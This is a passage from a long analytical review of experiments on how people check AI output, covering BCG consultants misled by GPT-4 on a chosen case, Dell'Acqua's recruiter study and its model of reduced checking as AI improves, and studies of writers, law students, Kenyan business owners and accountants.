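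Even a clear interaction would cover only a narrow range of experience. BCG's report describes the participants as junior staff with up to four years of work experience on average, and about half had been at the firm for no more than a year. Tenure at BCG also leaves out experience gained elsewhere, such as an engineer's years in industry. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution in a note that more experienced managers might respond differently, although elsewhere they call the participants "experienced". The consultants did have relevant expertise. BCG accepts about 1% of applicants and uses cases of this type to choose them, and most of the participants solved the Kleding case without AI. So the experiment shows that AI can still mislead people who are good at a task. It cannot show whether these consultants resist being misled better than novices or worse than veterans, because no outsiders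 or senior partners took part.

The evidence on baseline skill is slightly more informative. Consultants who had solved the first case, about Kleding's sales channels, were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, but this estimate also combines all three groups. Candelon and colleagues report AI's effect by skill level. Performance on the case fell by 23% overall, which is the 19-point drop as a share of the control group's score. It fell by 17% among the consultants who had ranked highest at the start and tended to fall further among weaker ones. Greater skill may therefore have reduced the loss, but it did not prevent it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants on the shoe tasks but not on this case.

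The researchers also asked about AI experience, including how often participants used ChatGPT and how well they knew prompting techniques. They used the answers only as statistical controls, so the article does not show whether regular users did better. Adding these controls hardly changed the estimated harm. Consultants who called themselves very open to new technology did about as well as the rest.

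### Wrong notes that read well

Two more groups of graders, business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part, scored how clear, persuasive and well supported each note was, without being told which brand was right. The table shows that they gave higher scores to notes written with GPT-4, both overall and among notes that recommended the wrong brand.

Wrong notes by consultants working alone averaged 5.3 out of 10. GPT-4 raised a wrong note's score by an estimated 1.8 points, or 1.4 for consultants who had also received the overview. That puts a wrong note written with AI at about 7, about a point above the 6.0 that graders gave to *correct* notes by people working alone.

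These estimates are imprecise, because only 20 of the 105 wrong notes came from people without AI. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because those who failed on their own were probably weaker consultants, while those who failed with GPT-4 included people who would have solved the case without it and who may write better notes anyway. That can hardly explain the whole difference, though, since among consultants without AI, correct notes scored only 0.6 points higher than wrong ones.

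The quality of the argument was never much help to a manager trying to spot wrong notes, and it becomes unreliable when the writers use AI. By the same estimates, correct notes scored 0.7 points higher than wrong ones among AI users who had the overview, but 0.4 points lower among the other AI users. The share of wrong notes also rises from 15% to about 29% or 40%, depending on the AI group. A manager who looked closely only at the clumsy notes would miss most of the wrong ones.

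A better check would be to have a colleague who has not seen the note choose a brand from the original files. Going by the control group, that colleague would be right more than eight times in ten but would need about 38 minutes. GPT-4 saved only 7 to 12 minutes per note, so if the firm checked every note this way, it would spend more time on the case than if nobody had used AI. A manager could save time by instead asking the note's author which interview remarks affect the figures, and why. An author who had relied on GPT-4's summary might struggle to answer, although the experiment did not test this.

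The experiment also did not test whether managers would have approved the wrong notes. The graders' job was to judge the writing and reasoning, not to look for mistakes. A partner who knows the client might have seen at once that the brand was wrong.

### One case and one model

The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing in 2023 that finding a suitable task "wasn't easy", because people had to be able to solve it and GPT-4 had to get it wrong in a convincing way. Anyone who follows the AI on such a task must do worse than a competent person working alone, but the researchers could not know beforehand how many consultants would follow it. The 19-point loss applies only to this deliberately chosen case. It is not the average loss from using GPT-4 in consulting, which would depend on how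 often such cases come up.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single failure task is a limitation. Relying on one task also makes the evidence for a jagged frontier weaker than the evidence for the fall in accuracy. The idea of a jagged frontier requires tasks on either side to seem equally hard to the people doing them. BCG's designers intended the two sets of tasks to be comparable, but no participant did both, and the researchers introduced the concept after registering their plans for the study.

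GPT-4, the model used in the experiment, is long out of date. In *Sign of the future*, a 2026 post about GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, Mollick wrote that many things AI used to be bad at, such as math, had become trivial for it, but that the frontier was still jagged. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading models have passed human experts on well-specified tasks with a clear standard of success, but that people keep an advantage in areas such as long projects and knowing how likely they are to be right. The Kleding case has one right answer and all the evidence is in two files, so a current model would very probably solve it, although the published article gives results only for GPT-4.

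Newer tests make the evidence harder to find. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), an AI system has to solve consulting cases by questioning an interviewer played by another language model. The interviewer reveals certain facts only if the system asks for them, and the conversation ends after at most 12 rounds. A system that failed to ask could still write a sound argument from what it had been told, and a reviewer who saw only that argument would have no interview notes to check it against. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has models answer questions about business-school cases and scores the answers against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Both tests measure what AI can do alone, so they don't measure how many people would accept its wrong answers.

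Nobody appears to have repeated the BCG experiment with a newer model. The closest study is a second experiment at the same firm, which *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) reported a year after the first. In it, consultants attempted data-science tasks. On the task of building and assessing a predictive model, those with AI scored nearly 25 percentage points below a benchmark set by data scientists, and BCG found that they were more likely than the control group to be misled. This agrees with the earlier result, on a different kind of problem.

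Another task was to check and correct statistical work produced by ChatGPT. Consultants with AI assistance scored 20 points higher than those without it, and only 12 points lower than the data scientists. People without statistical training could evidently use AI to find some of an AI's mistakes. The data scientists still did better, as one would expect if domain expertise helps. But they were a benchmark rather than a randomly assigned group, so they may have differed from the consultants in more than their training.

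*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that bears on whether people can learn where the frontier lies. The researchers had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool and introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Participants therefore do not seem to have treated failure on an easy task as a stronger warning. The consultants had even less to learn from, because they used GPT-4 on only one Kleding case, or two if they had taken the course, and graders marked their notes only afterwards.

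## The recruiter experiment

In the BCG experiment, every consultant with AI used the same model, so the results cannot show how people's attention changes as AI becomes more reliable. The study's first author, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, had already studied this question with professional recruiters. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that people check a better AI less, which can make the decisions they make with it worse, and that experienced recruiters account for most of the effect. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and its AI systems were prediction algorithms rather than language models. They predicted whether a job candidate was good at math and recommended whether to interview that person.

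### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

The paper begins with a mathematical model in which a reviewer has to accept or reject a candidate, who is either good or weak. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the AI's precision, *a*, determines how informative the score is. Good candidates' scores have the density *a* × *s*^(*a* − 1), and weak candidates' scores have its mirror image, *a* × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1). When *a* is 1, both densities are flat and the score provides no information. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and weak candidates' scores near 0.

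From the score, the reviewer works out the posterior, which is the probability that the candidate is good given everything known so far. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior = *s*^(*a* − 1) / [*s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)]

A right decision earns the reviewer 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The reviewer can check the candidate, which costs *C* and always reveals the truth. Without a check, the reviewer picks the more likely verdict. With a posterior of 0.9, for example, the reviewer accepts the candidate and is wrong one time in ten. A check is therefore worthwhile only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. This is the earlier rule about the cost of a check, for the case where a check never fails and a mistake loses the reviewer 1.

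Suppose *C* is 0.2. The reviewer accepts a candidate unchecked once the posterior passes 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. That happens when *s*/(1 − *s*) exceeds 4^(1/(*a* − 1)). The chance that a weak candidate scores above this threshold is (1 − *s*)^*a*, with *s* at the threshold. A good candidate has the same chance of scoring so low that the reviewer rejects them unchecked. The overall error rate is therefore:

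error rate = (1 + 4^(1/(*a* − 1)))^(−*a*)

| Precision *a* | AI right on its own | Candidates the reviewer checks | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

When *a* rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the AI improves a great deal, but the joint error rate triples. An imprecise AI seldom gives a score strong enough to act on, so the reviewer checks nearly everyone. A more precise AI gives many such scores. The average chance of error in an unchecked decision then falls from 14% to 7%, but there are six times as many unchecked decisions. The joint error rate falls again only when the AI is nearly perfect.

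The reviewer is acting rationally here, not lazily. After subtracting the effort of checking, the reviewer's average payoff rises from 0.81 to 0.88 as *a* goes from 1.5 to 2.5. The employer is worse off if it pays for the mistakes and gains nothing from the time saved.

Whether a better AI leads to worse decisions depends on more than how much better it is. The two imperfect algorithms in the experiment were right about 75% and 85% of the time. With *C* at 0.2, the model predicts almost the same joint error rate for both, 4.0% and 4.1%. If checking takes less effort (*C* = 0.1), the better algorithm leads to a higher joint error rate, 1.6% against 1.0%. If checking takes more effort (*C* = 0.3), it leads to a lower one, 7.1% against 9.0%. The model therefore shows that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but it predicts this for these two algorithms only if checking takes little effort.

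In the model, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions because checking is assumed to always find the truth. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity, and notes that if checks could fail, accuracy would still dip as the AI improves, but would start from a lower level. He also proves that a reviewer who underrates the AI makes more accurate decisions than one who judges it correctly, but the proof works only because an extra check can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. When real reviewers are less accurate than the AI, distrust can easily make their decisions worse.

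Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more optimistic result with a different model, in which a worker divides limited effort among many projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI raises total output, because the worker can put the saved effort into more projects. Output can fall only if the worker overrates the AI. If the worker underrates it, output still grows, but more slowly. The results differ partly because Dell'Acqua counts mistakes per decision, whereas Qi and Wang measure total output, which can rise even if the worker makes more mistakes per project.

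### Judging math ability from a job application

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience in the field, and most lived in the United States. He paid them for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to interview. They were told to consider only math ability. The applications described real people who had taken the numeracy test in the OECD's international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at math and could mark every decision as right or wrong. Recruiters clicked buttons to open parts of an application, such as the candidate's education, and the website recorded their clicks and time.

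A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from one of three systems. The "good AI" was the most accurate of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and was right about 85% of the time. The "bad AI" combined two average algorithms from that study and was right about 75% of the time. Both systems made real prediction errors, unlike the biased résumé recommendations that researchers planted in experiments covered later. The "perfect AI" passed on the correct answer instead of using an algorithm.

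Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be. They reviewed the first four applications alone and the next eight with AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162.

He measured accuracy as the share of right decisions and on a 10-point scale that also took confidence into account. On that scale, a confident right answer scored more than a hesitant one, and a confident mistake scored least. Each group's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without AI plus the group's estimated difference.

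| Group | Right decisions | 10-point score | Followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI did slightly better than those with the stronger one. They also spent about 50% more time on each application and followed the AI's advice much less often.

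But the time figures do not fit the model well. In the model, people without AI check the most, and any useful AI reduces effort. In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while the weaker AI made recruiters slower. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, so the slower recruiters do not seem to have opened much more of each application. They may have spent the extra time wondering whether to believe a recommendation they disagreed with.

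### What recruiters did with the advice

A recruiter who paid no attention would have followed the better AI every time and been right 85% of the time. The recruiters in the experiment overruled it in about a quarter of cases and were right 74% of the time.

Dell'Acqua does not report catch rates or false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the published averages. For every 100 recommendations from the better AI, recruiters corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and rejected about 18 of its 85 right answers. That is a catch rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. About seven in ten of their interventions were therefore mistaken. They overlooked almost half of the AI's errors, but underreliance led to far more wrong decisions than overreliance did.

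By the same calculation, recruiters would have had to catch about 95% of the weaker AI's errors while rejecting 31% of its right answers. That catch rate seems unlikely, since recruiters without AI were wrong on 28% of all applications. If recruiters had ignored the weaker AI completely and made mistakes unrelated to its own, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, more than the reported 53%. Perhaps the AI's mistakes fell on candidates whom people found easy to judge, although the instructions described those candidates as "close calls". Otherwise, the reported follow rate may be wrong.

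People who retell the study often exaggerate the contrast. In his account in *Co-Intelligence*, part of which appears on Big Think, Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI "blindly" followed its recommendations and made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The recruiters with high-quality AI were actually about 2 points more accurate, though the difference is not statistically significant.

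The paper's abstract adds that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. The results give little sign of this. These recruiters' accuracy advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second. They did get faster relative to that group, taking about 12 seconds longer at first and 8 seconds longer later, so they may have learned to reach the same accuracy with less effort.

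### Experienced and less experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI's advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both used the good or the perfect AI. The underlying results measure each group's gain over recruiters of similar experience who had no AI.

| | Less experienced (49 recruiters) | More experienced (113 recruiters) |
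|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without AI | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Gain with the 75% accurate AI | 0.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Gain with the 85% accurate AI | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Gain with the perfect AI | 16.8 points | 10.9 points |

With the better AI, experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones but still made more right decisions, about 74% against 72%, because they started from a higher level. They ended up behind only with the perfect AI, at about 84% against 87%. On the 10-point scale, the two groups gained almost the same amount from the better AI (0.06 and 0.07 points). These results therefore give very little support to the claim that experience is a handicap with a good but imperfect AI.

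The result for the perfect AI is more informative, because anyone who overruled it was wrong. Experienced recruiters must have overruled it about 16% of the time and the others about 13%. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experts' tendency to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. Other studies, covered in a later section, also find that experts overrule good advice.

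All of these differences could be due to chance. The less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, or about 12 for each of the four conditions. If the subgroups are treated as separate samples, the gap in gains is 2.7 points with the weaker AI (standard error about 3) and 5.9 points with the perfect AI (standard error nearly 4). Neither gap is statistically significant, and Dell'Acqua does not report a test of whether the effects differ by experience.

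The measure of experience is weak too. Recruiters counted as experienced if they agreed that they had "considerable experience" in recruiting, which most did. They answered the question after the task, so their answers might partly reflect how well they thought it had gone. Dell'Acqua found similar results with other cutoffs, but those relied on the same kind of self-rating.

Recruiting experience is also not quite the same as expertise in this task. Recruiters normally weigh many qualities, but here they had to guess someone's score on a math test. Without AI, the experienced recruiters were only about 3 points better at this than the rest. A former math teacher with no background in hiring might have beaten both groups. The four applications that everyone reviewed alone at the start could have provided a rough measure of baseline skill, but Dell'Acqua used them only as a statistical control.

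The pattern was similar for AI experience. The 47 recruiters who said they had used AI advice in hiring before gained 4.6 points from the weaker AI, 0.6 from the better one and 7.9 from the perfect one. The other 115 gained 1.9, 2.3 and 14.3 points. Recruiters with AI experience also slowed down the most with the weaker AI, taking 16 seconds longer per application than similar recruiters without AI. The paper does not separate AI experience from recruiting experience, so some of the same people may account for both results. These differences are no more reliable than those for recruiting experience, but they do not support the idea that people who are used to AI simply trust it more.

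### How strong is the main result?

The weaker AI's advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. For right decisions, it is one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the better AI to a 4-point advantage for the weaker one. On the 10-point scale, the difference is 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the control variables. The evidence for a difference therefore depends on how confident recruiters were rather than how often they chose the right candidates. Right decisions matter more to an employer, who has to decide whether to interview a candidate.

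The paper also estimates that following the AI more often lowered accuracy among recruiters using the two imperfect systems. This estimate is the same difference between the two groups divided by the difference in how often they followed the advice, so it adds no independent evidence.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Jason Collins (2024) calculated the same accuracy figures of about 72%, 75% and 74% but drew the opposite lesson. Recruiters' interventions made no overall difference to accuracy with the weaker AI, and reduced it from 85% to 74% with the better one. Collins argues that if accuracy is the aim, employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

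Collins also points out that the experiment changed more than the AI's accuracy. The instructions said that the better AI performed "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it chose. For the weaker AI, the wording was "well", "some mistakes" and "pleased". Any of these phrases might have made recruiters more or less careful. Collins suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect. If so, a firm could keep its better AI and describe it more modestly.

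The practice round probably did little to correct the impression these descriptions left. Over eight applications, an AI that is right 75% of the time makes two mistakes on average, and one that is right 85% of the time makes 1.2. Many recruiters would have seen no difference between them, so most of what they knew about their AI came from the wording of the descriptions.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort. That seems fair, since the weaker AI's effect on time is large and statistically significant (p < 0.01), whatever its cause.

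Besides the accuracy figures, Dell'Acqua gives two reasons for keeping recruiters involved. Managers are reluctant to leave hiring entirely to machines, and a person might notice when applicants tailor their résumés to get past an algorithm. The applications in this experiment came from survey data, so recruiters had no chance to show that advantage. Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and both measures of accuracy before he contacted any recruiter, which makes it less likely that he picked the more favorable measure afterwards. But the registration was under embargo, and Collins could not check it.

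Dell'Acqua suggests designing systems that keep people engaged, and does not advise employers simply to buy worse AI. He also expects that stronger incentives might help. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where he works, gives examples such as pointing out borderline cases or asking people to engage with an application before they see the recommendation. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. The article also calls the results "clear and striking", which fits the time figures much better than the accuracy figures.

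### Publication and later evidence

Dell'Acqua's doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), has a chapter on the same question as the paper, how to keep people engaged when they work with AI. The paper itself does not appear to have been published in a journal, and in 2026 the HBS AI Institute still cited it as a 2022 working paper. Other researchers nevertheless cite the finding on experience as established. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, repeats it without mentioning the size of the subgroups.

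No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment, either. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, argues that readers should barely change their minds about a new effect in this field until independent, preregistered studies confirm it. By that standard, the advantage of the weaker AI is still a hypothesis.

Newer research on recruiters does not settle whether a better AI makes them less careful. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments on a hiring platform, in which some recruiters could read a report on an interview that an AI had conducted with the candidate. The candidates they shortlisted were 17.5 to 20 percentage points more likely to pass a final interview with a person than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone, although the estimates are imprecise.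 The results suggest that AI can help recruiters choose, but the reports gave recruiters new information about candidates, and the researchers did not vary how accurate the AI was.

The closest later test, in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), used a different task. Members of the public judged whether statements were true with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Participants saw the probability that the AI assigned to each statement and could look things up. This resembles Dell'Acqua's model, in which the reviewer sees how strong the AI's signal is before deciding whether to check each case.

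Participants checked less when the AI was more certain, as the model predicts. They spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. But the effect was too weak to make better information harmful. In the second stage of the experiment, participants judged 72.3% of statements correctly when they saw the AI's assessments and 68.9% when they did not. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that checking less made participants' own information only slightly less accurate. The larger problem was that participants trusted their own judgment too much. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it.

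The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and left the uncertain statements to people, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would be with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, if people responded to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone was right about 86.4% of the time. If people saw its assessments and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%. Leaving only the most suitable 14% of statements to people would bring accuracy to 86.7%, barely more than the model alone. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and specialists might have added more.

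## Experiments with writers, accountants, law students and business owners

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters received an AI verdict on each candidate. Office workers more often ask AI for text or ideas, and several experiments have compared how stronger and weaker performers do with that kind of help. Most scored the finished work without recording whether anyone noticed a mistake, so they are better evidence on who gains from AI than on who catches its errors.

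### Writers who handed in the AI's text

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment from January and February 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals did two writing tasks from their own occupations. The participants, who included marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, wrote texts such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. After the first task, a random half got access to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Professionals from the same occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Each participant's grade on the first task served as the measure of skill.

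With ChatGPT, people finished the second task 11 minutes faster than the control group, which took 27 minutes, and their grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations. Those with low grades on the first task gained one to two points, while those with high grades kept them and finished sooner. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group but 0.14 with ChatGPT, so a writer's own ability had little effect on the result.

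A third of the participants with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and most for two minutes or less. Much of the editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. Longer editing was not associated with higher grades, and the submitted texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output.

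Noy and Zhang's experiment measured speed and output quality, not error detection, so the results do not show that the writers overlooked errors. The tasks did not require precise facts, partly because checking every claim would have cost too much. A writer who removed a false statement might therefore have received the same grade as one who left it in. Of the participants with access to ChatGPT, 68% had never used it before.

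Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern in a larger study, which followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The study did not measure how many bad suggestions each agent rejected, but the drop in quality among the best agents suggests that they accepted some replies worse than their own.

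### Law students, with and without a control group

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. With its help, students at the bottom of the class improved a great deal, while those at the top did worse.

*High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (Duncan, 2023) reports that the scores of 48 students rose by 29% on average and by 45% among weaker students, but fell by 20% among the best. Practice Source gives the same three numbers as percentage points, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. For example, a fall from 80 to 64 marks out of 100 is 20% but only 16 percentage points.

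Even the direction of the effect could be partly due to chance. The researchers compared students' AI-assisted scores with their own earlier exam scores, and the top scorers on any exam include some who were lucky that day. Those students tend to do worse the next time, and unlucky students tend to do better, with or without AI. This is regression to the mean. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the correlation of 0.41 between tasks implies that someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the first would, on average, score only 0.41 standard deviations above it on the second. Exam scores are probably more consistent than scores on short writing tasks, but the top quarter of 48 students is only 12 people.

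GPT-4 with the best prompts also outscored the average student who had access to it. Students may have rejected its correct answers or written worse prompts than the researchers did. The exam scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they do not measure error detection either.

In summer 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran a randomized trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sixty law students each drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, completing some tasks with GPT-4 and others without. The researchers cite the earlier exam study as an example of imperfectly matched groups. In their own trial, they measured each student's skill by the grades on tasks done without AI, and graders did not know which work was AI-assisted.

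GPT-4 made the students between 12% and 32% faster, depending on the task. The changes in quality were small, from a gain of 0.24 to a loss of 0.07 on a four-point grading scale. Weaker students gained the most on the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful. Before they knew their grades, students also correctly guessed which tasks it had helped with most. This suggests they had some sense of which tasks GPT-4 was good at, but a student who knows that an AI is better at contracts than at memos still has to find the specific errors in a memo.

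*AI-Powered Lawyering*, led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, gave upper-level law students six assignments. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model from 2024), or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students took part, and both tools substantially improved the quality of four of the six assignments. The trial also counted one kind of error, hallucinations. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

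The students therefore missed at least some of the facts that o1-preview invented. But the number left in the finished work depends on both how many the tool invented and how many the students removed. Two might remain because the tool invented ten and a student caught eight, or because it invented two and the student caught none. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would have to compare the AI's drafts with the students' finished work.

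### Business owners who received the same advice

An experiment with small-business owners in Kenya found the opposite of the pattern seen among writers and law students. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 owners from May to November 2023 and randomly gave 322 of them an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received links to business training guides. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenues and profits into an index and split the owners at its pre-experiment median.

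The published article *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the adviser made no detectable difference on average. But owners in the lower half did nearly 10% worse because of it, and those in the upper half may have done more than 15% better. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups is also significant (p = 0.02).

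Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers. The adviser offered three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner received nearly two dozen, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. The groups differed in which suggestions they acted on. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker performers more often followed generic advice to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger performers chose ideas that fitted their business, such as renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe or selling cold sodas to waiting customers at a car wash.

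The same advice can raise one business owner's profits and lower another's, depending on which suggestions each one follows. Suppose an owner receives 20 suggestions, of which 5 would raise profits by 15% and 15 would lower them by 10%. An owner who ignores them all sees no change, while one who picks a suggestion at random can expect profits to fall by 3.75%. An owner with a three in four chance of picking a good suggestion can expect profits to rise by 8.75%.

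Two conversations in the researchers' appendix suggest what selecting advice involves. The adviser told the owner of a fast-food stall, who was in the stronger half, to stand out with unusual dishes, a loyalty program and community events. The owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for customers on low incomes and that community events could require a lot of capital. The adviser then suggested cheaper versions, such as paper punch cards and specials at quiet hours. A milk seller from the weaker half accepted a suggestion to sell other dairy products, could not find a reliable supplier, and later reported that yogurt had not worked. The stall owner found the problem before spending any money, but these are only two cases, and the milk seller also recognized the failure once customers reacted.

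Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a different explanation earlier, in a February 2024 draft, where they attributed the losses to weaker performers seeking help with harder problems. None of the seven possible mechanisms they had registered in advance, such as better management practices and time management, showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. What the owners said they changed can plausibly be explained by how they selected advice, but the researchers did not assign anyone to choose well or badly.

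Low profits are also a rough measure of business judgment. An owner may earn little because of a bad location or a lack of savings, and someone without savings cannot buy gaming accessories however good the idea looks. A struggling owner may also cut prices out of desperation. The experiment measured the consequences of decisions, but it has no catch rate because nobody marked individual suggestions as right or wrong for each business.

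The adviser's effect did not differ detectably between owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week and those who did not (p = 0.52). According to the appendix, these frequent users made up 36% of the sample, which conflicts with the researchers' later statement in a magazine article that 80% had never used a generative AI tool. If the appendix is right, regular use did not noticeably help people benefit from the advice, although a modest effect could have gone undetected.

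### Accountants and the AI's confidence

In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie examined whether accountants use AI software's confidence scores to decide where to look for errors. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. The software categorized transactions and gave a confidence score. More experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low.

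Accountants' choice of tasks for AI also varied with their experience. A passage quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. Accruals take more judgment because they are revenues and costs that belong to a different period from the one in which the money moves.

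Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing how experienced and inexperienced professionals supervise an AI, but it measures intervention rather than detection. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 transactions as uncertain and gets 30 of those wrong, along with 18 of the other 900. An accountant who rechecks only the marked transactions can find at most 30 of the 48 errors. Finding those 30 would depend largely on paying attention to the score, which a novice could learn to do in an afternoon. Domain expertise would matter more for correcting them and for noticing the 18 errors that the software did not mark.

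Retellings of the result tend to sound more certain than the original. In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Murray (2025) writes that junior staff are more likely to accept output at face value even when the software flags it as uncertain. As quoted by CFO Dive, Choi and Xie wrote only that less experienced accountants "may" do this, or may use the AI's suggestions too little. The first would be overreliance and the second could be underreliance, and they need different remedies.

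The sample may also be smaller than it seems. Only nine of the surveyed accountants worked at the firm that partnered with the researchers, which *Sex, Drugs and Economics* describes as the source of the detailed task records. If the comparison by experience rests on so few people, one or two unusually careful senior accountants could explain much of the difference, however many transactions they handled.

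The study's quality measures also do not show whether the books were right. Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers used 12% more distinct accounts. A ledger can use more accounts because costs are classified more precisely, as when a cost moves from "payroll" to "bonuses", or because a cost is moved to "meals" by mistake. Choi and Xie (2025) note in the registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* that firms chose whether to adopt AI, so better-run firms may have adopted it first. A small pilot experiment assigned accountants at random, and those with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that the AI helped overall, but it does not show who noticed its mistakes.

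### Why weaker performers gain in one study and lose in another

The tasks differ in what the AI replaces. If a writer submits an AI draft unchanged, the gain is the quality of the draft minus the quality of what the writer would have produced, and it does not depend on the writer's judgment. The weakest writers therefore gain the most, and writers who are better than the AI lose. But if the AI offers many ideas of uneven quality, the gain depends on which ones the user picks, and people who know the business should pick better. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), a summary of experimental studies, likewise lists user expertise and the ability to evaluate outputs among the conditions for gains.

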